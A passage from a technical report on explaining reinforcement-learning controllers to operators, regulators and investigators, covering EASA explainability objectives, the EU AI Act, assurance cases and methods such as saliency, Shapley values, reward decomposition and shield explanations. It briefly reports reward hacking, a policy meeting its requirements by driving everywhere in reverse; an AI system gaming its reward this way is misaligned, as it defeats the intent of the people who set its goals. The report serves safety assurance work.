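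The lower workload in Toulouse and at the formaldehyde plant could therefore come from a clearer display or from less checking.

### Consequences, confidence and reasons

The pulp operators' graph, RTE's task list and the Toulouse heat map mainly show what will happen if the operator does one thing or another, and less of why the software prefers its choice. A good argument for this is that operators have the plant knowledge needed to judge consequences, but most lack the machine-learning knowledge needed to judge a network's reasons. Operators can also compare a predicted consequence with what happens next and so learn how far to trust the predictions.

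In the example of the aircraft and the no-fly zone, a display of consequences would show that both turns clear the zone. The reason "left, to avoid the zone" leaves this out.

However, if the predicted consequences come from the simulator that trained the controller, they share the simulator's errors. If a valve closes faster in the simulator than in reality, the controller will act too late and the display will still show a good outcome. An operator could easily take the agreement between prediction and advice for confirmation, when they agree because they come from the same source.

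An RL controller's confidence is also hard to show to operators. The gap between its Q-values can mislead them, because it is tiny when two actions are equally safe, like the aircraft's left and right turns, and can be wide in an unfamiliar state where all the Q-values are wrong. Operators need to know how likely the advice is to fail, and engineers can establish that only by comparing the controller's warnings with its record. The copper and pulp operators' trouble with the accuracy bands suggests that operators need careful presentation and some training to use even a sound figure.

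Explanations matter most when the operator and the software disagree. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work in which air traffic controllers found explanations particularly valuable for resolving these disagreements and for documenting decisions. When the advice matched what the controllers expected, explanations were often unnecessary and could overload them.

Suppose a distillation column's controller cuts the steam because a faulty sensor reads too high, although the column looks normal to the operator. The predicted effect of the cut looks fine, because the prediction starts from the same false reading. An importance score that ranks this sensor first shows the operator which instrument to check, though not what is wrong with the column.

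## What do regulators and accident investigators need?

Regulators and accident investigators depend on material that the developer prepared beforehand. Regulators use evidence about the controller, and investigators use recordings of what it did. Neither group can override a bad command, as an operator can, or retrain the network, as an engineer can.

Hardly any researchers have published work asking regulators or accident investigators which explanations they find useful. Innaxis, a research institute, describes an online workshop in February 2023 at which three representatives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) met eight people from a project on AI assistants for aviation. They discussed the planned case studies and the input the project needed from regulators, so this was a planning meeting, not a study of regulators' needs. Nearly all the other evidence about what regulators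 and investigators need comes from documents that authorities publish.

### EASA's two kinds of explanation

EASA certifies aircraft and drafts aviation safety rules for the European Union. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which describes what companies can expect when they apply for approval. EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability in the paper. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, while "operational" explainability is for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers.

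Nine objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover the engineers, authorities and investigators. Issue 02 does not deal with RL, but the objectives are easy to apply to the aircraft and the no-fly zone:

| Objective | What the applicant should do | For the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone except end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | Developers, certification staff, safety investigators |
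| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs explained | Whether any input could steer the agent into the zone |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document the explanation methods | Attributions for single turns, a summary of typical flights |
| EXP-04 | Report a level of confidence in the output | How likely the chosen turn is to lead to a safe crossing |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether the inputs stay within the operational design domain | Whether the zone is where it was in training |
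| EXP-06 | Monitor whether the outputs stay within performance limits | Whether the turns keep the aircraft an agreed distance from the zone |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the required level | An alert when it drops |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | The time and cause of each alert |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards, and provide a way to retrieve it | Every state and action of the flight |

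The operational design domain is the declared range of conditions in which the AI component is meant to work. EASA wants applicants to monitor the distribution of the inputs as well as their range. For example, the aircraft's agent was trained with a no-fly zone that never moved. If the zone moved 10 miles east, its coordinates would still be inside the airspace and would pass a range check, but a comparison with the training data would show that the agent had never encountered this situation.

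Only the first three objectives concern why the system behaves as it does. An applicant could meet the other six without being able to explain why the network selects left over right. This makes sense for a regulator, who approves a controller on evidence gathered under certain conditions and needs to know when it is operating outside them.

EASA is less specific about the reasons themselves. Under EXP-02, explanations should at least help to link inputs to outputs, detect remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour. The methods EASA mentions for EXP-03, such as saliency maps, are illustrations that mostly suit image recognition. EASA does not specify tools or processes, so how to achieve its objectives remains an open question, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026).

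Regulators still need this material after approval. If a company moves an approved system to another airport, EASA expects it to address EXP-03 to EXP-09 again. If the company only changes the computer that runs the model, EXP-04 to EXP-09 still apply.

Regulators and investigators need explanations even when nobody uses the system directly. EASA sorts AI systems into levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work in a team with them, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. Level 3B, which would include a fully autonomous flight, has no end user and so needs no operational explanations. EASA still expects development and post-ops explainability at every level, and how much it expects depends mainly on how serious a failure would be. The developer's evidence and the recorded data matter even more when there is no operator to notice a problem.

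### What EASA asks for on behalf of end users

Under EXP-10, the applicant works out which of the system's outputs need explaining to the end user. EASA then proposes five attributes of a good explanation:

- **Understandability** (EXP-11). The explanation is clear and unambiguous, and the user can make sense of it in the middle of the task.
- **Relevance** (EXP-12). The user can judge from it whether the system's decision is appropriate.
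- **Level of abstraction** (EXP-13 and EXP-14). The amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and users can adjust it where the system allows.
- **Timeliness** (EXP-15 and EXP-16). The explanation arrives when the user needs it, with more detail on request.
- **Validity** (EXP-17). The applicant makes sure that the explanation is valid.

EXP-18 and EXP-19 add training for users on what to do when the monitors raise an alert, and timely warnings of unsafe operating conditions.

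EASA's definition of relevance is hard to meet, because many explanations tell the user something true about the system without helping them decide whether to accept its advice. The copper and pulp operators found this with importance scores. To show that an explanation meets the definition, an applicant would have to test whether people reject bad advice as well as accept good advice.

EASA discusses in some detail when explanations should be given. If an AI system could lower an aircraft's landing gear, the crew would need to know before it did so, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. In an urgent situation, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. EASA also counts what users learn in training as "latent" explainability, since it lets them work out for themselves why the system acted as it did.

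EASA's guidance on how detailed explanations should be is more questionable. EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while users with little trust may want more. But users who trust a system too much most need something to check, even if they don't ask for it. An applicant who gave trusting users less detail could make over-reliance worse.

EASA covers validity, the attribute closest to faithfulness, in a single sentence. It suggests how an applicant might comply with most of the other attributes, but not with this one. An explanation could therefore be clear, relevant and on time but still misrepresent the network, and an assessor would have no agreed test for detecting the error.

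### A record that investigators can replay

EASA describes three uses for recorded data. The organisation operating the system uses it to check that people are using the system safely. The company that built the system uses it to look for gradual changes, such as inputs drifting away from those the company assumed during development. After an accident, official investigators use it to reconstruct what happened and prevent it from happening again, not to assign blame. The first two uses do not require a crash-protected recorder.

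Investigators need a recording that lets them reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour. It also has to show when communication or cooperation between the system and its user got worse, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. Recording should start by the time the system begins operating and continue until it stops. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its data for long periods without power. Investigators also need help finding the memory, and they need tools that convert its data into a readable form.

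Such a recording would be small for the aircraft in the example. Six inputs, three Q-values and one action make 10 numbers per step, or 3,150 for the 315-step flight. Because the policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value, investigators with a copy of the network could feed it the recorded states and check that it produces the same turns. A mismatch would point to a problem elsewhere, perhaps in the computer that ran the network or in the recording. Investigators could also change one input to see whether the agent would have turned the other way, but they would need a simulator to find out how the rest of the flight would have gone.

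EASA treats preserving the exact network that was flying as part of configuration management, which includes version control, archiving and retention periods for the model's data and the tools used to prepare that data.

Recording only the final commands could mislead investigators when there are safeguards between the network and the machine. At DIII-D, for instance, they would need both the network's original command and the limited one to tell whether the network or the software's limits had kept the heating power flat.

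Operational data also can't show why a policy learned a bad behavior. If the aircraft flew close to the zone because the reward function penalized detours too heavily, investigators would need the development records as well, because the flight recording does not contain the reward function.

### Draft guidance, proposed rules and law

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The new version extends the guidance to RL, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems. On 5 December 2026, EASA still listed it as "proposed".

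*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary of the opening chapters, indicates that EASA has kept its two kinds of explanation. It also describes two forms of supervision for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring. Remote oversight will depend heavily on the quality of the alerts, and the power-grid competition showed that it is hard for an agent to give useful warnings of its own failures.

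The concept papers are not binding, and EASA states in Issue 02 that they are not definitive guidance. But EASA already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular product that existing rules do not fully cover.

Formal rulemaking is a separate process. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, sets out four pieces of work: a general framework, guidance on how to comply with it, changes to the rules for the aviation fields named in the EU's AI Act, and changes for other fields such as aerodromes. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add RL later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation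 is now open*.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, but EASA had still not responded to them on 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which would adapt the framework to individual fields, was still to come. A company that wants approval for an RL flight controller therefore has draft guidance to work from, but EASA has not yet proposed binding rules for RL.

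The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its capabilities, limits and known risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance, override it and stop it. Both articles are mainly for users and supervisors, so they resemble EXP-10 to EXP-19 more than the objectives for engineers and authorities.

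Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act affect aircraft indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law, as EASA (2026) explains in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. EASA states on the page for NPA 2025-07 that the proposal is its response to the section of the Act containing Articles 13 and 14.

The articles could apply directly to an RL controller on a power grid, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in electricity supply. The 2024 text set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for such uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law has continued to change, and THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) gives 2 December 2026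 as the date from which some new rules apply. A summary of the 2024 text may give the wrong date, so developers should check the amended law.

In 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada also published joint principles, advising developers to consider how autonomous an AI system is together with how serious its failure would be. EASA likewise bases the amount of evidence on a system's level and criticality.

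### Building an assurance case for an RL controller

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a method for building an assurance case for an RL component. AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS, which was designed for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples.

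Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, without hitting an obstacle or spending long in areas that could damage its cargo. The method has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team studies the hazards and sets safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no longer than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.
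2. **RL requirements.** The team translates these into requirements for the RL component. Here they stay the same, because the component controls the whole vehicle.
3. **Data management.** A supervised model would need datasets at this point. For RL, the team writes a training plan and an internal test plan, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see.
4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train the policy, test it and log their choices.
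5. **Verification.** The independent team looks for conditions in which the policy fails.
6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy inside the full system and keeps a log of erroneous behaviour, which has to cover sequences of states because a single step may not reveal the cause.

Each stage produces part of the argument and its evidence, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. The vehicle passed the developers' 1,000 trials, reaching its goal in 60.2% of them. The independent team then ran 500 random trials and 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used model checking, which mathematically analyses a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, and estimated the model's probabilities from another 5,000 trials.

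| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| No longer than 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average | 17.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The random trials had not revealed the problem, which shows the value of a separate team with its own plan.

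A regulator could still question the passes. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 65%, so the true rate could easily be below the required 60%. The 57.6% result has an interval of about 51% to 64%, so that apparent failure could also be due to chance. The collision result for random starts is more certain, with an interval of about 4% to 8%.

The time in unsafe zones is a bigger problem because the requirement seems to set a limit for every mission, but the team compared that limit with an average across missions. If half the missions spent no time in unsafe zones and the other half spent 31 steps there, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the limit.

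The printed formulas also contain mistakes that an assessor should catch. The reward formula subtracts costs that are already negative, so as printed it gives the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The properties for model checking swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so one property requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that the team ran correct versions. But a formal check only establishes the property it is given, so an assessor has to be able to read and understand that property.

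Imrie and colleagues mention explainable RL in their introduction but do not include explanations among the evidence that the six stages produce. Explanations could still help at several stages. In stage 2, domain experts could look at how an early policy behaves and notice requirements that nobody had written down. In stage 4, a breakdown of the reward could show whether the vehicle avoids the obstacle because of the collision penalty or for some other reason. In stage 5, a search for small changes that alter the policy's choice could suggest other places to test, like the starts near the obstacle that the verification team tested. In stage 6, an explanation of a logged failure could help the team decide whether to retrain the policy or add a shield that replaces dangerous actions.

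In each case the explanation leads to something an assessor can check independently, such as a new requirement, a test result or a design change.

### Should explanations persuade a regulator?

Regulators have good reason to give tests and operating limits more weight than explanations. A regulator mainly wants to know how often the controller will fail under the approved conditions, and tests measure this directly, while an explanation of a single action does not. A limit on valve position also works whether or not anyone understands the network that controls the valve.

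EASA's documents largely support this order. In Issue 02, EASA calls explainability "impractical" unless the applicant has first established confidence in the system's performance through learning assurance, its term for controls on data, training and verification. In its conference paper, EASA advises other authorities to first ask applicants for the intended function, operational limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and plans for monitoring after deployment. That list does not include explanations, although transparency is one of the four themes of EASA's framework. The paper's longer set of questions for applicants includes explanations under the human role, along with alerts, override and training.

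However, tests also have limits. By the same arithmetic as for interview samples, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is easy in a simulator. For large passenger aircraft, authorities usually expect no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, and simulated hours count only as far as the simulator matches reality.

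Tests also check only the requirements that somebody thought to write. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. This could meet all three safety requirements but still be dangerous, depending on how the vehicle carries its cargo. They note that such reward hacking, where a policy earns a high reward through undesirable behaviour, may show that the requirements lack detail.

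Supporters of explanation can fairly cite this example, but anyone watching the vehicle would see it reversing without needing an explanation. A stronger example is the self-driving car whose planner ignored cyclists, a flaw that an explanation helped to reveal. The car would have passed any test of its braking because its emergency system did the braking. A regulator would want to know that the car relied on this system before approving a change to it.

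In that case, too, the explanation only raised a suspicion, which the researchers confirmed by examining the system's inputs. An explanation that points to a fault is useful even if the method is imperfect, because someone can check whether the fault is real. Finding nothing wrong is much weaker evidence, since an unfaithful method could hide a fault or a hopeful reader could overlook it.

An applicant could reasonably present an explanation as the reason for adding a test or a limit, then rely on the test results in the assurance case. Offering plausible attributions in place of tests would be harder to justify. A regulator who receives such attributions can ask whether anyone has tried the attribution method on a controller with a known fault.

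## What can technical explanation methods show?

Before trying an explanation method on a controller with a known fault, an assessor has to know what the method calculates. Two methods can both be calculated correctly and still give different results for which inputs mattered in the same turn. These differences are easy to trace in the example of the aircraft and the no-fly zone, because the network has only six inputs and three outputs.

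### Gradient saliency

Mehmeti and colleagues explained their agent with gradient saliency, which is quick to compute. For one state, it measures how strongly the highest Q-value responds to a very small change in each input:

saliency of input i = | ∂Q_max / ∂sᵢ |

Suppose the highest Q-value is 150, and adding 0.01 miles to the distance reading lowers it to 149.96. The derivative is −4 per mile, so the saliency, which is its absolute value, is 4. A computer gets all six derivatives from one backward pass through the network, much as it does in training. Mehmeti and colleagues rescaled the results and drew them as bars.

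In Mehmeti and colleagues' sample flight, the bars for the zone's coordinates were already significant during the first 140 steps and peaked between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed the zone. From step 200 until the flight ended at about step 315, the target dominated and the aircraft's east–west position became more prominent. They concluded that the agent had shifted its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

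They did not test this interpretation, and there is good reason to doubt it. The zone never moved in training, so the network could not learn what a change in its coordinates would mean. It could locate the zone from the aircraft's position alone, and the two constant inputs, multiplied by their weights, only added a fixed amount to each unit in the first layer. The gradient with respect to those inputs can still be nonzero, and it varies along the route as different units become active. A gradient peak beside the zone may therefore have little to do with avoiding it.

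The simulator calculates the distance reading from the aircraft's position, so the two always change together in flight. The gradient for distance is calculated as if the distance to the target changed while the aircraft's position stayed fixed, which never happens in flight.

Mehmeti and colleagues also differentiated the highest Q-value, which is a forecast of total reward, so their scores measure how each input affects that forecast rather than the choice between actions. If an extra mile of distance lowers all three Q-values by 4, distance gets a high score but has no effect on whether the aircraft turns. Explaining why the agent prefers left to right would require the gradient of the difference between the Q-values for those two actions.

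Researchers commonly draw stronger conclusions from saliency maps than the maps can support. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about RL agents. In all 46, researchers took a highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also used it to explain the agent's behaviour. They provided further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

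Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind on agents that played Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the saliency map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent was aiming for it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap. In the maze game Amidar, the map appeared to highlight nearby enemies more than distant ones, but measurements showed almost no relation between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on saliency.

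Another Amidar result is more favourable to saliency maps. They highlighted the displayed score throughout the game, and altering the score made the agent play worse. However, the maps looked much the same whether an alteration did a little harm or a lot, so they did not indicate how the agent used the score.

These agents received images, whereas the aircraft's agent receives six labelled numbers, so nobody has to guess which object an input represents. But showing that the output is sensitive to an input still doesn't show that the agent is trying to avoid the zone. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating the whole claim so that an experiment could refute it. For the aircraft, the claim would be that the zone's coordinates are salient because the agent has learned to use them to locate the zone and steer around it, wherever it is. An engineer could test this by moving the zone 5 miles east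 in the simulator, and the claim would be false if the agent still flew the old route.

### Shapley values

A Shapley value is an input's average contribution to an output, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the participants. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

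C is a set of inputs that does not include i, and the sum covers every such set. |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(C) is the output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in C come before i, and the second is the change in output when i is added to C.

Two inputs, distance and heading, are enough to show the calculation. Suppose an output is 0 when neither is known, 2 with only distance, 1 with only heading and 5 with both.

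| Order in which the inputs become known | Distance adds | Heading adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, then heading | 2 | 3 |
| Heading, then distance | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2 |

The shares of 3 and 2 add up to the full output of 5. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) explains that this is the only way to divide the output that meets four conditions. The shares must account for the whole change in output. Inputs that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and an input that never contributes must get nothing. When two outputs are added, each input's share of the total must equal the sum of its shares of the two outputs.

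The shares do not show how the inputs work together. Distance and heading are worth 2 and 1 separately but 5 together, and the formula splits the extra 2 points equally between them. A person who sees only "distance 3, heading 2" can't tell that distance alone is worth 2.

The biggest difficulty is deciding what "unknown" means. The network needs all six numbers to run, so each unknown input needs a substitute value, and the choice of substitutes, called the baseline, affects the scores. The marginal approach takes values from other recorded states, whether or not they fit the known inputs. The conditional approach averages only over recorded states that match the known inputs.

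Correlated inputs cause problems for both the marginal and conditional approaches. The marginal approach can combine a position at the top of the airspace, 39 miles from the target, with a distance reading of 5 miles. Training did not include such a state, so the network's output for it may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional approach for this reason.

But the conditional approach can give credit to an input that the controller does not use. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that follows road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. The sign with the right arrow always shows 10 miles, and the one with the left arrow always shows 2. Either item is enough to predict the turn, so the arrow and distance get equal scores, even if the vehicle uses only the arrow. In that case, an engineer could wrongly conclude from the scores that a broken distance display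 would send the vehicle the wrong way. The marginal approach has an advantage for this purpose because, like a faulty sensor, it produces combinations of inputs that never occur in normal operation.

Beechey and colleagues also separate three things that earlier work often confused: what the agent does, the return it then earns, and the return someone predicts. At the vehicle's first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The arrow determines which way the vehicle turns, so it gets a share of the credit for the behaviour, but it contributes nothing to the outcome. Similarly, whichever input makes the aircraft turn left could get a large share of the credit for that behaviour, although turning right would do almost as well.

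The computation required grows quickly with the number of inputs. Six inputs have 64 possible subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one neural network to estimate the output when some inputs are unknown and another to estimate the shares. They then spread any shortfall equally across the inputs so that the shares add up.

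The method provably gives exact values if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution, but engineers can't count on this in practice. The correction guarantees that the shares add up to the right total, not that each share is right. If the second network estimated 1 for distance and 2 for heading in the earlier example, the correction would add 1 to each. The resulting shares of 2 and 3 would have the right total but rank the inputs in the wrong order.

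Gradients and Shapley values usually explain a single decision. In *BXRL*, Rachum and colleagues propose studying an agent's habit by first defining it as a number. For the aircraft, this could be the share of a fixed set of approach positions from which the agent turns left. Researchers could then calculate how much each input, or each piece of training data, contributes to that number. Rachum and colleagues outline how existing methods could do this, but they have not implemented it.

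### When two attributions disagree

Gradient scores for the zone's coordinates peaked just as the aircraft passed the zone. Shapley values for the same coordinates would be exactly zero if the baseline came from the agent's own flights, because every recorded state has the same zone coordinates and replacing them with those from another state changes nothing.

Each result is correct for a different question. The gradient helps show whether a slightly wrong zone reading could disturb the controller. The Shapley value helps explain why the agent turned at one step and flew straight at another. The zone's coordinates can't explain that difference because they were identical at both steps. Bezold and colleagues found a milder disagreement between the two methods in one set-up of their compressed-air controller.

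Faithfulness therefore has to be measured against a stated question. A common test checks whether changing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest alters the output more than equal changes to low-ranked inputs do. For the aircraft, changing the distance reading alone creates an impossible state, so a large change in output may be poor evidence of how the controller behaves in real flights.

Atrey and colleagues avoid this by changing the game itself and redrawing the whole image. An engineer could likewise move the simulated aircraft 2 miles east, which would update its position and distance together. The resulting state is realistic, but the engineer can't tell which of the two inputs caused the response. Each test has a weakness, so it makes sense to run both.

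Engineers can also test the attribution method on a case with a known answer. They could train a second agent with random numbers in place of the distance reading, confirm that changing those numbers does not affect its choices, and then run the method. If the method still ranks that input highly, it has failed. Passing rules out a basic error but does not prove that the method is faithful for the original agent.

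### Reward decomposition

Reward decomposition, which the XRL-DINE dashboard uses, gives each type of reward its own Q-value, and the agent acts on the total. Suppose the aircraft's agent separates safety from progress and estimates these values at one step:

| Action | Safety | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Hold course | −9 | 8 | −1 |
| Advantage of turning | +8 | −2 | +6 |

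The agent turns because a gain of 8 in safety outweighs a loss of 2 in progress. This explanation, unlike a saliency score, shows a trade-off between two named actions in units the designers chose.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, also proposes a way to shorten the explanation when there are many types of reward, by giving only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If turning gained 8 for avoiding the zone and 3 for arrival but lost 2 for progress and 1 for the risk of touching the edge, avoiding the zone would be a sufficient reason by itself, because its gain of 8 exceeds the total loss of 3.

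The way the agent learns the separate values matters a great deal. In the method that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, each type c has its own version of the Q-learning update:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here r_c is the reward of that type, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total across all types in the next state. Every part therefore predicts the results of the same future behaviour.

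An older method, HRA, calculates the value of each part as if the agent will take whatever action is best for that part alone. For the aircraft, the safety value could be based on a wide detour and the progress value on the direct route, so their sum would not correspond to any flight an aircraft could make.

Juozapaitis and colleagues show the effect in a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. An HRA agent directly below the treasure kept moving into a wall because its gold value still counted gold it could fetch later. The world was small enough for the researchers to calculate the correct values exactly. The values from their recommended method were very close to the correct ones, while HRA's were far off.

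The HRA agent's values were wrong as forecasts, but the agent chose its actions by adding them up, so they faithfully explained why it stayed by the wall. The researchers found the problem by looking at the values separately. An explanation can therefore be faithful to a decision and still misrepresent its consequences. An engineer could use such values to find the fault, but they would mislead an operator who took them for forecasts.

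*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a user study that revealed another fault. The study recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and were shown bars for its separate reward values, saliency maps, both or neither. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its allies even when it was attacking an enemy, although it attacked allies only when it had no other option. It had learned these values while sometimes acting at random, so they included penalties for mistakes it no longer made.

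Only eight participants noticed this, and all of them had seen the reward bars. Only the group that saw both bars and maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. Participants' accuracy in predicting the agent's next move varied widely between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving over time. The bars can therefore expose a fault, but most lay people will not spot it.

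Reward decomposition also has limits that better training cannot remove. It shows that holding course has a safety value of −9 but not which features of the situation led the network to that estimate. The designers also choose the categories, so the same turn gets a different explanation if they count the penalty for touching the edge of the grid under progress instead of safety.

The agent has to learn the separate values during training, so engineers can't just split the output of an existing network. They could simulate the flight after each action and add up the rewards of each type, but this would show each action's consequences, not the numbers the network compared. Software called *TalkToAgent* (2025) also divides Q-values by time, to show when each expected reward would arrive.

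### Fitting a tree to the network

A decision tree looks more complete because it gives if-then rules for the whole policy. Saulières lists 17 works that fit trees to trained policies. To build one for the aircraft, an engineer would run the network in the simulator and record each state with the network's action. A tree-fitting program would then try many tests, such as "Is the aircraft less than 8 miles from the zone?", and keep the one that best separated the actions. It would repeat this within each branch until the tree reached a set size.

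Engineers usually check the result on new flights by measuring agreement:

agreement = states where the tree and the network choose the same action / all states tested

This number can be high for a useless tree. If the network held course in 95% of recorded steps, a tree with the single rule "hold course" would agree with it 95% of the time. But if the aircraft started out pointing at the target, that tree would fly it straight into the zone.

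A more detailed tree can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose 300,000 recorded states include 600 in which the aircraft has to turn at once to stay out of the zone. If the tree is wrong in half of those 600 and right everywhere else, it still agrees with the controller in 99.9% of all the states.

The tree can also be safer than the network it imitates, which is worse for an engineer looking for faults because the tree can omit them. If the aircraft clips the zone on one flight in 500 because of a single bad decision, and each flight has about 300 steps, one decision in 150,000 is bad. A tree that leaves out that decision would still agree with the network more than 99.999% of the time, but anyone who read it would conclude that the controller never enters the zone. High agreement can therefore conceal a dangerous error, though this example doesn't measure how often that happens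 in practice.

Engineers can reduce the risk by weighting each disagreement between the tree and the network by the resulting loss in Q-value. In the earlier illustration, the network's Q-values were 150 for left, 149 for right and −190 for holding course. A tree that chose right instead of left would lose 1 point, while one that held course would lose 340. However, because this weighting relies on the network's Q-values, it won't reveal a danger that the network has underestimated.

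Testing readable substitutes in unusual conditions is also important. Bezold and colleagues warn that they may be reliable only where there is plenty of training data. The aircraft's recorded flights would include few states very close to the zone, because a trained agent avoids them. An engineer could start extra flights there and report agreement for dangerous situations separately.

### Explaining the shield

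To report dangerous situations separately, one must define danger. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses such a definition to explain a shield, a component that blocks actions whose risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. A shield is usually a large table listing the allowed actions for every state, so it can be almost as hard to read as the network.

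Their method needs a model of the system that gives the probability of each possible next state. It first calculates the risk of a state, which is the probability of breaking the safety rule within a set number of steps even if the agent acts as safely as possible. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

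Here h is the number of steps considered. An action counts as safe if its risk is no higher than a threshold that the user chooses. This gives four categories of state:

| Category | Definition | For the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Every action is safe | Ten miles from the zone |
| Critical | Some actions are safe and others are not | At the last point where turning can clear the zone |
| Dangerous | No action is safe, but the rule is not yet broken | Half a mile from the zone and pointing at its centre, where 5-degree turns come too late |
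| Unsafe | The rule is already broken | Inside the zone |

The shield allows every action in a safe state and only the safe ones in a critical state. In a dangerous state it allows only the least risky action.

Rieder and colleagues then explain the shield at three levels. The first is a decision tree that sorts states into the four categories. The second is a smaller tree that shows which actions the shield allows in the current kind of state. The third traces what could happen after a blocked action, even if the agent acted as safely as possible from then on.

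The paper illustrates this with a vehicle 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classes the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second shows that braking is the only action allowed, because the distance is below 5 metres. If the user asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed, the third level shows that it would then be 2 metres away and would hit the obstacle even if it braked.

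Explanations can also involve probabilities. For a grid of slippery ice with holes, the researchers set the risk threshold at 7.5%. The shield blocked a move north from one square, and the third-level tree showed paths into a hole with a combined probability of 8%.

Unlike a tree fitted to a neural network, the first-level tree matches the shield's classification in every state of the model. Rieder and colleagues report these sizes for simulated driving and for an aircraft that has to stay near the centreline while taxiing:

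| Task | States in the shield's table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
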